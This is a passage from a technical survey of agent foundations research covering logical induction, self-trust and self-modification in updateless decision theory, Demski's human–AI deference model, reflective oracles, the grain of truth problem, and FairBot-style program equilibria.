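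Eisenstat's prior modifies one that Demski published in 2012. Both draw random sentences. A later version of Demski's prior instead draws programs that can print infinite lists of sentences, so some infinite sets of axioms have positive probability. *Further Progress on a Bayesian Version of Logical Uncertainty* looks for the corresponding improvement to Eisenstat's prior.

### Actions the agent never takes

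Logical induction does not solve the five-and-ten problem. An agent that used it could estimate its chance of getting $10 for taking the $10 note by dividing the price of "A outputs 10 and U pays 10" by the price of "A outputs 10". If the agent always takes the $5, both prices approach zero and their ratio could be almost anything. A trader that bet the estimate was too low could profit only if the agent took the $10, so the market may never correct it.

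In 1993, a mathematician asked what would follow if Fermat's Last Theorem were false could sensibly answer that certain unusual elliptic curves would exist. Andrew Wiles completed the proof in 1994, and anything can now be derived from assuming the theorem is false. Before such a proof is found, an inductor's prices have to allow for both possibilities. Garrabrant and colleagues see some reason to hope that the prices do so sensibly, but they could not prove it.

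*A Theory of Bounded Inductive Rationality* (Oesterheld, Demski and Conitzer, 2023) applies a similar idea to decisions instead of beliefs. Its agent faces a series of decisions and considers hypotheses that predict high rewards for particular choices. Roughly, the agent is rational if it tests every efficiently computable hypothesis infinitely often and follows those whose predictions come true. If the five-and-ten problem came up repeatedly, one hypothesis would be "take the $10 note and get $10". The agent would have to test this hypothesis, find that it is correct, and go on taking the $10. Because the agent actually tries the alternative, it needs no account of what would happen if a program did something it will not do.

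Oesterheld and colleagues also study how such agents interact. They prove a folk theorem, a type of result in game theory showing that repeated play can lead to many different outcomes, including cooperation.

Testing hypotheses in this way works only if decisions recur and the agent survives its tests. Like Kim and Lee's version of Self-AIXI, an agent that could drop an anvil on its own processor would eventually test that action too.

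## Trust in successors based on expected utility

A theory as strong as Peano arithmetic cannot prove its own soundness, but a logical inductor can roughly trust its own later probabilities. Demski and colleagues credit Stuart Armstrong with noticing in 2013 that Löb's theorem does not hold for probabilistic reasoning. This raised the hope that expected utility maximisers could trust their successors without the unusual theories that proof-based agents need.

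### Where Löb's proof breaks down

If an agent can reason about its own probabilities, we can replace "T proves φ" in Löb's theorem with "P(φ) is at least 90 per cent". The new theorem would be that the agent can prove φ if it can prove "if P(φ) is at least 90 per cent, then φ".

A contradiction, ⊥, is a counterexample. The agent can prove that ⊥ is false, so it can also prove that it gives "not ⊥" a probability close to 1. If it also knows that the probabilities of a statement and its negation add up to 1, it can prove that P(⊥) is below 90 per cent. It can therefore prove "if P(⊥) is at least 90 per cent, then ⊥", because it has proved the condition false. The new theorem would then let it prove ⊥, which no consistent agent can do. PA avoids this because it cannot prove the corresponding statement, □⊥ → ⊥.

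The original proof fails at the step that uses fact (c), □φ → □□φ. The agent can know its own probabilities only approximately, because exact knowledge would lead to paradox. If P(φ) is exactly 90 per cent, the agent can be sure that P(φ) is above 89.99 per cent, or any other figure below 90, but not that it is at least 90. The self-referential sentence L now means "if P(L) is at least 90 per cent, then φ". Because of the lost precision, the argument shows only that φ follows if P(L) is slightly more than 90 per cent. This is weaker than L, so the proof cannot go on to derive φ.

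Without Löb's theorem, an agent may be able to trust its successor, but it still needs a reason to, and Armstrong did not supply one. Demski prefers this approach anyway, explaining in a comment on *Seeking Collaborators* (2024) that probabilistic results look strong enough and need "much less suspicious-looking solutions" than proof-based ones.

*Probabilistic Tiling (Preliminary Attempt)* (2018) argues that an expected-utility maximiser will keep choosing successors of the same kind if, among other things, it can work out what any rival program would do next. Suppose the agent earns a reward for performing a "hamster dance" but only half remembers the steps, while another program knows them. The agent gains by turning itself into that program unless it can compute the program's next move, in which case it copies the move and keeps its own way of deciding.

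The argument relies on exact equalities that hold for logical inductors only in the limit. It also fails if the agent sometimes acts at random, but without random actions, the agent's estimates for actions it never takes may become meaningless. During the discussion, the post's author also became less confident in an assumption about how far an agent can trust its future probabilities.

### Trustors, trustees and effective policies

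The 2025 paper by Demski and colleagues sets out a more general framework. The trustor and the trustee are each an agent at the moment of a single decision, and they may be the same agent at different times. The trustor trusts the trustee if it would not prefer to modify the trustee when given the opportunity. This kind of trust depends on which modifications are available. The trustor can also be a person and the trustee an AI, and the question is then whether people would have reason to wish the AI decided differently.

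A policy assigns an action to every observation, and Demski and colleagues call each pairing of an observation with its action a policy-point. Memory counts as part of the observation. A self-modifying action fixes the actions in some of the other policy-points.

Suppose a robot's policy π is to solder its own circuits in the morning and press a red button in the evening, but the soldering will make it press a green button instead. Every self-modifying action has a double that looks the same from outside but leaves the robot unchanged, such as pretending to solder. To find the effective policy, written eff(π), we replace a self-modifying action with its double and write the change it would have made directly into the policy, repeating this until no self-modifying actions remain. The robot's effective policy is to pretend to solder in the morning and press green in the evening, which looks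 the same to an outside observer as the original.

### Choosing every action at once

UDT 1.1 compares whole policies using the agent's initial beliefs. Let E(u | π) be the expected utility if the agent's policy is π. The theorem for UDT 1.1 needs one assumption, Policy Fairness:

if eff(π₁) = eff(π₂), then E(u | π₁) = E(u | π₂).

In a fair world, an agent's results depend on what it does and not on how it came to do it. A world that penalises agents for walking east is fair, because an agent can walk another way, but one that penalises them for being written in C++ instead of Python is unfair. Some assumption of fairness is unavoidable, since an unfair world could penalise agents for staying as they are. But this assumption excludes some ordinary situations, such as one where a customer deals only with programs whose code they can audit.

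Under Policy Fairness, UDT 1.1 never strictly prefers a self-modifying policy:

1. Take any self-modifying policy πₘ.
2. Its effective policy, eff(πₘ), contains no self-modifying actions, so eff(eff(πₘ)) = eff(πₘ).
3. By Policy Fairness, πₘ and eff(πₘ) have the same expected utility.
4. UDT 1.1 considers eff(πₘ) too, so πₘ cannot be better than every policy without self-modification.

The two policies tie, so the agent might still modify itself, but it has nothing to gain by doing so.

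Demski and colleagues find this result unsatisfying because it avoids the problem behind the Vingean principle. The agent settles every action in advance with a single calculation, so it never has to trust a decision it has not already made.

### Assuming that one's actions fit together

UDT 1.0 chooses its response to each observation separately, while unsure how it will respond to the others. This is closer to the situation of an agent that cannot predict its successor, but it gives the agent a new reason to modify itself. In the game with the red and green buttons, an agent that expects to press red on the other occasion presses red and gets $5. If it could rewire itself to press green next time, it would press green now and get $10.

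Demski and colleagues exclude such cases with an assumption called Policy Coordination. Let π* be the agent's own policy, and let E(u | o: a) be the expected utility if it responds to observation o with action a. The assumption is that

if E(u | π) ≥ E(u | π*), then E(u | o: π(o)) ≥ E(u | o: π*(o)) for every o.

So if another policy is at least as good overall, each of its actions must also look at least as good when the agent considers it separately. This condition fails in the case of the two buttons. Pressing green both times is the best policy, but an agent that expects to press red on the other occasion will judge pressing green to be worse than pressing red.

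Under both assumptions, UDT 1.0 never strictly prefers a self-modifying action. Suppose it did strictly prefer one, so that its policy included that action. By Policy Fairness, the effective policy is just as good overall. By Policy Coordination, the harmless action that replaces the self-modifying one in the effective policy is at least as good, which contradicts the strict preference.

The proof is short because it relies almost entirely on Policy Coordination. The agent trusts its other decisions because the theorem assumes that they never conflict, and the proof uses no facts about how the agent makes them. Demski and colleagues call Policy Coordination a "bold and unjustifiable assumption".

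### Trust through knowledge of the decision rule

Their main theorem replaces Policy Coordination with assumptions about what the agent knows of its own decision rule. For the robot, let E(a) be the expected utility of doing a in the morning, and E(a, b) that of doing a in the morning and b in the evening. Let m be soldering, m̂ pretending to solder, and g pressing green. In what follows, a ranges only over morning actions that do not modify the robot. The theorem assumes that each modification changes exactly one policy-point, here the one for the evening, and that the action it forces is not itself self-modifying. Demski and colleagues call this Limited Self-Modification. The proof is a chain of comparisons:

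1. E(m) = E(m̂, g). Soldering is worth the same as pretending to solder and then pressing green. This assumption is Fine-Grained Fairness.
2. E(m̂, g) ≤ max(a) E(a, g). Pretending to solder is one of the harmless morning actions, so the best of them is at least as good.
3. max(a) E(a, g) ≤ max(a, b) E(a, b). Green is one of the evening actions, so the best pair of actions is at least as good.
4. max(a, b) E(a, b) ≤ max(a) E(a, "the evening action in the best pair"). The robot loses nothing if it knows the evening action only by this description. This assumption is Faith in Joint Argmax.
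5. max(a) E(a, "the evening action in the best pair") = max(a) E(a, "the evening action UDT 1.0 picks"). The robot is certain that the two descriptions refer to the same action. This assumption is Action Coordination.
6. max(a) E(a, "the evening action UDT 1.0 picks") = max(a) E(a). The robot is already certain that it will follow UDT 1.0 in the evening, so the description adds no information. This assumption is Knowledge of Decision Procedure.

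Soldering is therefore worth no more than the best harmless action. The robot reaches this conclusion knowing which rule it will follow in the evening but not what it will do, as the Vingean principle requires.

Action Coordination still excludes some coordination failures, but it is weaker than the condition Demski and colleagues assumed in an earlier version of the theorem. That condition required that learning the action taken on one occasion never change which action was best on another. The two-button example always violates it, because pressing either button on one occasion makes the same button best on the other. The example violates Action Coordination only if the agent, considering one occasion by itself, would choose red.

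### Knowing how good an unknown move will be

The fourth step is the most doubtful. An agent can reasonably know that its later choice will be the best one by its own standards, but Faith in Joint Argmax also requires it to assign the correct value to that choice before knowing what the choice is. Demski and colleagues compare this to knowing how good one's next chess move will be before knowing the move, and call it almost a violation of the Vingean principle.

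A small example shows why the proof needs this. Suppose the robot values pressing green in the evening at $10 and pressing red at $5, whatever it does in the morning. It is certain that it will follow its rule, but it has not finished the calculation and thinks there is a 20 per cent chance that the rule will select red. It then values its unknown evening choice at

0.8 · $10 + 0.2 · $5 = $9.

Soldering guarantees green and is worth $10, so the robot prefers to solder. Any doubt an agent has about the result of its later thinking can give it a reason to settle that result now.

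The assumption is an inequality, so an agent that overestimates the value of its later choices also satisfies it. The theorem shows when an agent will not interfere with its later self, but not that the later self deserves this trust. In the procrastination paradox, for example, every agent trusts its successor to press the button, and none presses it.

The proof also nests expectations, so the agent needs probabilities about its own probabilities. Christiano's probabilistic logic allows these without contradiction, but it is uncomputable.

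Limited Self-Modification is also a severe restriction. An agent that builds a successor with a different design, or rewrites its own decision rule, changes its response to many observations at once. The theorem does not cover such changes, which were the original reason for studying the subject. Demski and colleagues expect that later work can weaken the restriction considerably but not remove it for agents that learn. An agent cannot learn from experience whether a permanent change to itself was good, because at any time it has seen only some of the consequences.

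In their framework, a self-modifying action also always works, and it cannot check the current policy before changing it. A real robot altering itself with a soldering iron might damage something else. Demski's follow-up paper, *Communication & Trust*, drops the special class of self-modifying actions and gives every action some chance of disrupting the agent's computation. *Understanding Trust: Project Update* (2026), also by Demski, describes that paper as an incremental improvement.

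### Updatelessness with bad early beliefs

An updateless agent's decisions can only be as good as its initial beliefs. In *Coherent Care* (2026), Demski calls the need to supply them "a real cost of UDT", which causal and evidential agents avoid by using whatever they believe at the time. One unsettled question is which mathematical truths the initial beliefs should include. The problem is acute if a logical inductor supplies these beliefs, because its early prices can be almost anything.

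Demski and colleagues use a variant of counterfactual mugging to describe what they want instead. Omega's coin now has an unknown bias, with every bias equally likely, and Omega shows the agent some practice flips before the flip that counts. The right decision depends on how Omega works out whether to give the $100 after tails:

- Omega may ask what the agent would have done after heads, given the same practice flips. The agent should then use the flips to estimate the probability of heads, h, and pay if 100(1 − h) is greater than 10h, which means if h is below 10/11.
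- Omega may instead give the $100 with a probability equal to the agent's overall chance of paying, averaged over all the practice flips it might have seen. The agent should then pay whatever the flips showed.

An updateless agent thus uses the evidence exactly when Omega does. Demski and colleagues want an agent to treat the results of its own calculations the same way, so that bad early beliefs stop mattering unless the agent has good reason to keep them.

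They do not yet know how to achieve this, partly because it is unclear what counts as an observation when an agent learns by thinking. They propose using the agent's complete list of beliefs. For a logical inductor, however, a sentence that states all of a day's prices is longer than any sentence that has a price on that day. Unpublished work by Eisenstat assigns probabilities to these oversized sentences so that

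P(φ) = Σ(Q) P(tomorrow's prices are Q) · Q(φ),

where P gives today's probabilities and Q(φ) is the price of φ in the list Q. Each change in prices then counts as an ordinary update on learning the new list. But the equation also has a useless solution, in which the inductor is certain that tomorrow's prices will be the same as today's. Every real change would then be an event to which it had given probability zero. Demski and colleagues conjecture that a few more conditions of this kind would be enough for a better theorem about UDT 1.0.

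### Errors that vanish on average

*Tiling Without Omniscience* tries to replace exact knowledge of the later choice's value with estimates that improve through experience. Ed, a mathematics PhD student who gives no surname, wrote this research note and published it on a personal website. The note is undated but cites a manuscript dated 16 September 2025.

Ed first allows an error of ε in the fourth step of the chain. The steps before and after do not enlarge this error, so the conclusion becomes that a self-modifying action is worth at most ε more than the best harmless one. Errors in the fifth and sixth steps add to this bound in the same way.

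The agent then faces the same decision repeatedly and learns as Oesterheld and colleagues' agents do, by testing hypotheses that predict high rewards. Ed argues that its average error over the first T decisions approaches zero as T grows. The agent could still make large errors forever, provided they become rare enough. For example, an agent that is wrong by 0.5 on decisions 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on makes 11 such errors in its first 1,024 decisions, for an average error of about 0.005. This would be harmless for most purposes, but a low average doesn't help much if one of those errors leads the agent to rewrite itself permanently.

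Ed's main result also needs an assumption called branch independence: what the agent does at one observation must be no evidence about what it does at another. A small table of values from the note shows why. Here the robot chooses A or B in the morning and X or Y in the evening:

| Morning action | With X in the evening | With Y in the evening |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.9 | 0.2 |
| B | 0.8 | 0.1 |

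A is better than B whatever happens in the evening. But if the robot believes that it does Y whenever it does A, and X whenever it does B, UDT 1.0 values A at 0.2 and B at 0.8, so it chooses B. The robot would then also have a reason to modify itself, because a self-modifying action that looked like A from outside and forced X in the evening would be worth 0.9.

The table has the same structure as Newcomb's problem. A corresponds to taking both boxes, and the robot's own evening action takes the place of the prediction. If the link between the two actions is real, choosing B is sensible because it yields 0.8 instead of 0.2. Branch independence therefore excludes both mistakes and cases in which an agent is right to treat one of its actions as evidence about another.

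Ed suggests two ways of doing without it. The first is to consider only situations in which the robot's actual morning action is the best match for every possible evening action. The robot can check this, but the best possible outcome may lie outside those situations. The second is for the agent to commit to trying every combination of actions infinitely often, at ever longer intervals, so that it learns each value in the table directly. Random actions defeated the 2018 argument, but these experiments become too rare to affect the average.

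With this second method, the agent never has to test an irreversible self-modification, because under Fine-Grained Fairness it can test the harmless double together with the action the modification would have forced. The agent must still test everything else in the table, however dangerous. Ed acknowledges that an agent that decides only once cannot use this method.

The note weakens one assumption of the 2025 theorem but keeps others. Each modification still changes a single policy-point, and the version with branch independence relies on extra conditions on the agent's beliefs that Demski and colleagues had only sketched. Ed also points out that the proof uses a single set of prices. A successor that ran its own logical inductor would have different prices, and the trustor would need a way to compare them with its own.

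### One inductor for people and one for AI

Demski has since moved on to a version of that question. According to *Abram Demski*, a profile by the AI safety mentoring programme MATS, Demski now gives less priority to perfecting decision theory and wants to model something closer to what happens in leading AI laboratories. In the new model, one logical inductor represents human scientific and philosophical progress, another represents the progress of AI, and the question is when the first should trust the second.

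The theorem about a logical inductor's trust in its own later prices does not show that it can trust a successor just because the successor is also a logical inductor. If both receive the theorems of PA, both will eventually price each theorem close to $1, but they can disagree for arbitrarily long before then, and forever about sentences that PA neither proves nor disproves.

Demski's criterion for trust comes from philosophy. Dorst, Levinstein and colleagues (2021), in *Deference Done Better*, define deferring to an expert as preferring to make any decision using the expert's opinions instead of one's own. Suppose a person thinks φ is as likely as not, and can either decline a bet or accept one that pays $1 if φ is true and costs $1 if it is false. Deciding alone is worth nothing on average. Now suppose an AI will report a probability of either 90 or 10 per cent, each equally likely, and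 the person expects these figures to be accurate. Letting the AI decide is worth

½ · (0.9 · $1 − 0.1 · $1) + ½ · $0 = $0.40.

The preference counts as deference only if it holds for every decision, so an AI that was reliable about φ but not about some other question would not qualify.

A simpler criterion would be to adopt whatever probabilities the expert has. Dorst and colleagues point out that this leads to contradictions when the expert is modest, meaning less than certain of deserving deference. Let S be the statement "the opinions that deserve deference are exactly these", followed by a list of the expert's opinions. Anyone who learns S is certain of it, but under the rule they would have to adopt the expert's lower probability for S. This modesty matters for logical inductors, which are never perfectly sure even of their own prices.

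Demski describes the work so far in *What Comes with Cheap Math* (2026). Demski and Anson Berns translated the philosophical results into the language of logical induction and tested proposals for trustworthy AI against the criterion. Berns concentrated on negative results and Demski on positive ones. They did most of the mathematics with Claude Opus 4.8 and had it check the proofs in Lean, a program that verifies each step. Lean cannot check whether a theorem matches its English description, and Demski several times found large gaps between the two. Demski released the transcripts and drafts for others to use, and was still writing out the results by hand to be sure of understanding them.

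Demski also lists the model's limitations. Its agents take both boxes in Newcomb's problem and are not updateless, so the model lacks what UDT was meant to provide. It does not account for self-fulfilling prophecies, in which a prediction comes true because somebody acts on it. It covers only what an AI should be trained to aim at, not whether training would produce an AI with that aim.

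## Modelling other agents of equal power

Demski's model deals with when one reasoner should rely on another. If the two also compete or bargain, each has to predict a reasoner as capable as itself, which is also trying to predict it. Game theorists have studied players who start with a list of strategies an opponent might follow, give each one a probability, and update the probabilities as they watch the opponent play. In 1993 Ehud Kalai and Ehud Lehrer studied such players in a game repeated forever, where each always chooses what is best given its beliefs. They proved that play eventually comes close to a Nash equilibrium, in which nobody could gain by changing strategy alone, if each player's beliefs contain a "grain of truth", meaning that they give some positive probability to the strategies the others really use.

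The condition is hard to meet, because the best reply to an uncertain mixture of strategies is often a strategy that isn't on the list. *A Formal Solution to the Grain of Truth Problem* (Leike, Taylor and Fallenstein, 2016) describes a small list that works for the repeated prisoner's dilemma. All but one of its strategies cooperate until a certain round, or until the opponent defects, and then defect forever. The other never defects first. Whatever probabilities a player gives these strategies, its best reply is also on the list. Two such players either cooperate forever or eventually defect forever, depending on their initial beliefs. But if the list also includes tit for tat, which copies the opponent's last move, the best reply is no longer on it.

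Meulemans and colleagues explain why adding the missing replies one at a time does not help. If Alice adds Bob's strategy to her list, her beliefs change, and her best strategy may change too. Bob then has to add her new strategy, which may change his, and so on. The grain of truth problem is to find a large list that already contains the best strategies of players who use that list.

### Matching pennies

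In matching pennies, two players each choose heads or tails. The first wins a dollar if the choices match, and the second wins it if they differ. Fallenstein, Taylor and Christiano (2015), in *Reflective Oracles*, imagine that both players are deterministic programs with unlimited computing power and a copy of each other's code. If the first will play heads and the second can predict this, the second plays tails. But if the first can predict that, it plays tails instead. The two programs therefore can't both predict each other correctly. If each tried to simulate the other, it would have to simulate the other simulating it, without end. A halting oracle can't help, because it can't predict programs that consult it.

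Game theorists usually solve this by letting the players randomise, and the only equilibrium is then for each to play heads half the time. But the theorist has to list the players in advance and treat them differently from everything else. An agent in the physical world has to find its opponents among other objects, such as rocks and clouds. Fallenstein and colleagues wanted an agent that could reach the game theorist's answer while treating its opponent as an ordinary part of its environment.

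### Reflective oracles

A reflective oracle answers questions about programs that can flip coins and consult the same oracle. A query consists of a program M, which outputs 0 or 1, and a threshold p. Roughly, it asks whether M outputs 1 with a probability greater than p. The oracle must follow three rules:

- If P(M = 1) > p, it answers yes.
- If P(M = 1) < p, it answers no.
- If P(M = 1) = p, it may give either answer, and may choose at random with any probabilities.

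The third rule avoids the diagonal argument by letting the oracle answer randomly about a program that does the opposite of whatever the oracle predicts.

An agent with two actions can use the oracle to choose between them. Let u₁ and u₀ be the expected utilities of actions 1 and 0, on a scale from 0 to 1. The agent writes a helper program that outputs 1 with probability

½ · (1 + u₁ − u₀).

The helper outputs 1 with a probability above one half exactly when action 1 is better. The agent asks the oracle whether the probability is above one half, and takes action 1 if the answer is yes.

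In matching pennies, let heads be action 1, and let a and b be the probabilities that the first and second players choose heads. The first player wins with probability b if it plays heads and 1 − b if it plays tails, so its helper outputs 1 with probability ½ · (1 + b − (1 − b)) = b. The second player wins with probability 1 − a if it plays heads and a if it plays tails, so its helper outputs 1 with probability 1 − a. The oracle's rules then determine both numbers:

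1. Suppose b is above one half. The oracle must answer yes to the first player, so a = 1. The second player's helper then never outputs 1, so the oracle answers no and b = 0, a contradiction.
2. Suppose b is below one half. The oracle answers no to the first player, so a = 0. The second player's helper then always outputs 1, so b = 1, another contradiction.
3. So b is one half. If a were above one half, b would be 0, and if a were below one half, b would be 1. So a is one half too.

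Both queries are exactly at the threshold, and the oracle answers each one yes half the time. The players' randomness comes entirely from the oracle. Fallenstein and colleagues prove that such agents always play a Nash equilibrium. These agents use causal decision theory, so they defect in the prisoner's dilemma, even against an exact copy.

To prove that reflective oracles exist, Fallenstein and colleagues consider a complete table of guesses. It gives, for every query, the probability that the oracle answers yes, and for every program, the probability that it outputs 1. They then define which revisions of a table are acceptable:

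- For each query, the revised answer must follow the three rules, using the probabilities in the old table.
- For each program, the revised probability comes from running one step of the program and averaging the old probabilities of the states it might reach. If that step consults the oracle, the average uses the old table's answer.

The proof requires a table of answers that is an acceptable revision of itself. Brouwer's theorem, which is used to find the prices in logical induction, does not apply directly because it requires a continuous rule, and here the required answer jumps from no to yes at the threshold. A generalisation of Shizuo Kakutani's theorem allows such a jump if every value in between is acceptable at the threshold. This condition is met because the answer there can be randomised.

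This proof gives no method for finding the oracle, but Leike and colleagues found a reflective oracle that is computable in the limit, meaning that a program can print guesses for each of the oracle's answers that converge to the right probability, though nobody can tell how close the guesses have come. At stage k, the program assigns rounded probabilities to the first k queries and checks them by running the queried programs for k steps. If it finds no acceptable way to extend these assignments to the next stage, it goes back and tries different ones. Each stage has finitely many options, and at least one sequence of assignments can be extended forever, so every choice eventually stops changing.

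### Learning to predict an equal

Leike and colleagues use a reflective oracle to build a list of environments that solves the grain of truth problem. The list contains every environment that a program with access to the oracle can generate. If a program might run forever without giving an output, the oracle fills in the missing probability. A weighted mixture of everything on the list is also on the list, and programs with the oracle can compute the best policy for that mixture. An environment that contains other agents that choose their policies this way is therefore on the list too.

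A grain of truth is not enough if the players don't know what game they are in. Leike and colleagues describe two players of matching pennies who don't know the rules, or even that they have an opponent. The first repeats heads, heads, tails forever, and the second always plays heads. The first wins two thirds of the time, though it could win every time by always playing heads. The second could also win every time, by playing the opposite of the first player's pattern. But each started out strongly believing that any departure from its routine would mean zero reward forever, and it never tests this belief because the routine earns it a reasonable reward.

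Thompson sampling avoids this problem. The agent picks a hypothesis at random, according to its current probabilities, follows the best policy for that hypothesis for a while, and then picks again. If all the players do this, then for any margin ε, the probability that a given player is within ε of its best possible reply approaches 1. However, this standard compares a player's prospects only with the best still available to it, so a player that has permanently lost all future reward while exploring meets it perfectly. The players are also not guaranteed to learn how others would respond to moves that nobody makes.

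Leike and colleagues also said that Kalai and Lehrer's theorem applied to players who do know the game. *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games*, by Wyeth, Hutter, Leike and Taylor, says that the 2016 paper did not fully formulate or prove this claim, and supplies the proof. The players know their own payoffs, see each other's moves, and repeat the game forever. They do not need to know that the others reason as they do. In matching pennies, players who care almost entirely about the next round end up choosing heads about half the time. This is surprising, because a player that maximises expected utility never needs to randomise.

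Earlier theorems had suggested that no such result was possible. John Nachbar listed several reasonable conditions that no set of strategies can meet all at once. One is that for every randomised strategy in the set, the set also contains a deterministic strategy whose every move the randomised one would make with at least some fixed probability. The oracle's list breaks this condition because it contains a strategy that, in round t, queries the oracle for the t-th program's move and plays the opposite. Every deterministic program therefore eventually makes a move that this strategy would never make.

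Dean Foster and Peyton Young made a different argument, in which each payoff changes by a tiny random amount. Two actions are then almost never exactly equal in value, so rational players do not randomise, and in matching pennies they cannot both predict each other and play well. Wyeth and colleagues reply that their framework does not allow payoffs to change by arbitrary real numbers. They add that the oracle can make two actions exactly equal in value by influencing the players' beliefs through the programs that never halt. This answers the objection mathematically, but it shows how much the result depends on all players consulting the same oracle. Wyeth and colleagues call that assumption critical and find it hard to justify, except perhaps for members of a common culture or parts of a single mind.

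### Agents that predict themselves along with the world

These players learn about their opponents only from what they observe. Meulemans and colleagues study agents that also learn from their own actions, as joint AIXI does. They call each hypothesis a "universe" because it covers the agent as well as its surroundings.

Including a universe in which the agent acts at random avoids the division by zero in the five-and-ten problem, but the agent's estimates for actions it never takes may still not be sensible.

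Joint AIXI can fail to learn a simple pattern because no hypothesis on its list predicts the agent's own actions. Meulemans and colleagues give two ways to construct a list that contains the agent. The first extends reflective oracles from environments to whole universes. The second replaces the oracle with a Reflective Universal Inductor, a predictor that the programs on its own list can query, so a universe on the list can contain agents that use the same predictor. They prove that such a predictor exists. With either list, the agent's predictions about its own behaviour and that of other agents converge to the truth.

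Like any agent that uses evidential decision theory, such an agent can cooperate with a copy of itself in the prisoner's dilemma. A simple calculation shows how much similarity this takes. Suppose the agent gives probability s to its opponent being an exact copy, and otherwise expects it to cooperate with probability c, whatever the agent does. With the payoffs used earlier,

cooperating: s · 2 + (1 − s) · 2c

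defecting: s · 1 + (1 − s) · (2c + 1).

The difference is 2s − 1, so the agent should cooperate if it thinks the opponent is more likely than not to be a copy.

Meulemans and colleagues argue that agents often have good reason to expect other agents to be similar to them. Two AI systems may come from the same base model, or may have arrived separately at the same solution to a problem. A preference for short programs also favours similarity, because a second copy of an agent takes only a few extra bits to describe, while an unrelated agent needs a program of its own. They prove that an agent that starts with this preference always sees some connection between its policy and its environment, but the proof does not show that the connection is strong enough to make cooperation worthwhile.

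When these agents meet, they converge to what Meulemans and colleagues call a subjective embedded equilibrium, in which each agent does approximately the best it can given its beliefs, including those about how similar the others are to it. Those beliefs can remain wrong about actions nobody takes. For example, an agent that always defects may never find out that its opponent would have cooperated in return. An embedded equilibrium, in which the agents respond to their real similarities, requires further conditions.

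### Programs that read each other's source code

If agents can read each other's code, they don't need to guess how similar they are. In 2004, Moshe Tennenholtz defined a program equilibrium as a pair of programs, each able to read the other, where neither player would do better by submitting a different program. In the prisoner's dilemma, the simplest cooperative example is two copies of a program that cooperates if its opponent's code is identical to its own and defects otherwise. This cooperation is fragile, because adding a comment to one copy makes both defect.

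*Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (Barasz, Christiano and colleagues, 2014) replaces the test for identical code with a search for a proof. Its program FairBot cooperates if Peano arithmetic (PA) proves that its opponent cooperates with it, and otherwise defects. If PA is sound, no opponent can exploit FairBot, because it cooperates only with programs that cooperate with it.

When two FairBots meet, each seems to be waiting for the other to go first, so one might expect both searches to fail. In fact both programs cooperate, as Slepnev first proved. Let A mean "the first FairBot cooperates" and B mean "the second FairBot cooperates". PA can carry out this argument:

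1. □B → A. The first FairBot cooperates if it finds a proof that the second does.
2. □A → B. The same is true of the second.
3. □(A and B) → (□A and □B). A proof of both statements yields a proof of each.
4. □(A and B) → (A and B). This follows from the first three lines.
5. A and B, by Löb's theorem.

Since PA proves that both FairBots cooperate, both of their proof searches succeed. Löb's theorem, which stops an agent from trusting its successor's proofs, thus allows two unrelated agents to cooperate. The FairBots can use different programming languages, and even different formal systems, provided the systems share enough theorems.

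The result depends on which action needs a proof. If two programs each defected when they could prove that the other would defect, and otherwise cooperated, both would defect. The proof is the same five lines, with "defects" in place of "cooperates".

FairBot also cooperates with CooperateBot, a program that always cooperates, and so gets 2 when it could get 3. PrudentBot corrects this by making two checks. It cooperates only if

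- PA proves that the opponent cooperates with PrudentBot, and
- PA together with the axiom "PA is consistent" proves that the opponent defects against DefectBot, a program that always defects.

CooperateBot fails the second check. FairBot passes it, but the proof requires the extra axiom. FairBot defects against DefectBot only if PA has no proof that DefectBot cooperates, and PA cannot rule out such a proof without assuming its own consistency. Once the second check succeeds, the first leads to the same circular argument as between two FairBots. These are the payoffs to the program in each row:

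| | CooperateBot | DefectBot | FairBot | PrudentBot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FairBot | 2 | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| PrudentBot | 3 | 1 | 2 | 2 |

Barasz and colleagues use a facetious example to answer the worry that taking advantage of CooperateBot is unfair. A person with a cold can stay home or go out and infect friends, while the virus could mutate into something much worse but almost certainly won't. The payoffs can form a prisoner's dilemma in which the virus always cooperates, but nobody feels obliged to cooperate in return by going out and spreading it.

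No program, including PrudentBot, can be best against every opponent. Barasz and colleagues describe TrollBot, which cooperates only with programs that provably cooperate with DefectBot. TrollBot therefore defects against PrudentBot, because PrudentBot defects against DefectBot. The researchers think such opponents are unlikely to arise naturally, but they couldn't turn this idea into a useful definition of an optimal program.

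### Cooperation with a limited search

FairBot searches through infinitely many proofs, so no real computer can run it. *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* (Critch, 2016) considers a version that checks only proofs of at most k characters and defects if it finds none. Critch asked dozens of mathematicians and computer scientists what two of these programs would do against each other. None initially gave a correct answer with a valid argument, and most expected both searches to end without finding a proof.

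For large enough k, both programs cooperate. Critch proves a version of Löb's theorem for proofs of limited length. Roughly, suppose T proves, for every k, that a statement about k is true if it has a proof of at most f(k) characters. If f grows fast enough, T then proves the statement for every k above some threshold. A single general proof covers all these values of k. Applying it to a particular k adds only about as many characters as it takes to write k, so the proof's length grows much more slowly than the limit of k characters, and the proof fits within that limit once k is large enough.

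Critch proves that two different programs cooperate if each accepts a short enough proof that the other will cooperate, searches through longer proofs when the other's code is longer, and has a high enough limit on proof length. The theorem does not specify how high the limit must be. The programs could be impractical, because the number of possible proofs grows exponentially with length.

Critch points out that no program can defect against FairBot while FairBot cooperates, because FairBot cooperates only when it has proved that its opponent will. This is his reply to a causal agent, who might object that FairBot could do better by defecting while its opponent cooperates. The same reasoning shows that two FairBots are in equilibrium, as *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving* (2025) argues in an appendix. If one player submitted a program that defected, FairBot would defect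 too, and the player would get 1 instead of 2.

Barasz and colleagues ask whether their results imply that sufficiently intelligent agents will cooperate in the prisoner's dilemma, and answer "In a word, no, not yet." Their programs exchange source code with perfect reliability, which people cannot do and which governments and companies manage only loosely. Critch, Dennis and Russell show in *Cooperative and uncooperative institution designs* (2022) that even with full transparency, some designs that look likely to defect against each other cooperate, and some that look likely to cooperate defect. The researchers list ten open problems and call the outcomes of even single games poorly understood.

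### Which equilibrium?

Many games have several equilibria, and neither reflective oracles nor FairBot determines which one the agents reach. Suppose two drivers meet on a narrow road and pass safely if both keep left or both keep right. Both outcomes are equilibria. So is each driver choosing a side at random with equal chances, which leads to a crash half the time. Fallenstein and colleagues prove that, for every Nash equilibrium of a game, some reflective oracle makes their agents play it. Which side the drivers take depends on the oracle, and the theory gives no reason to prefer one oracle over another. When players learn about each other over time, their initial beliefs can determine the outcome, as in the repeated prisoner's dilemma.

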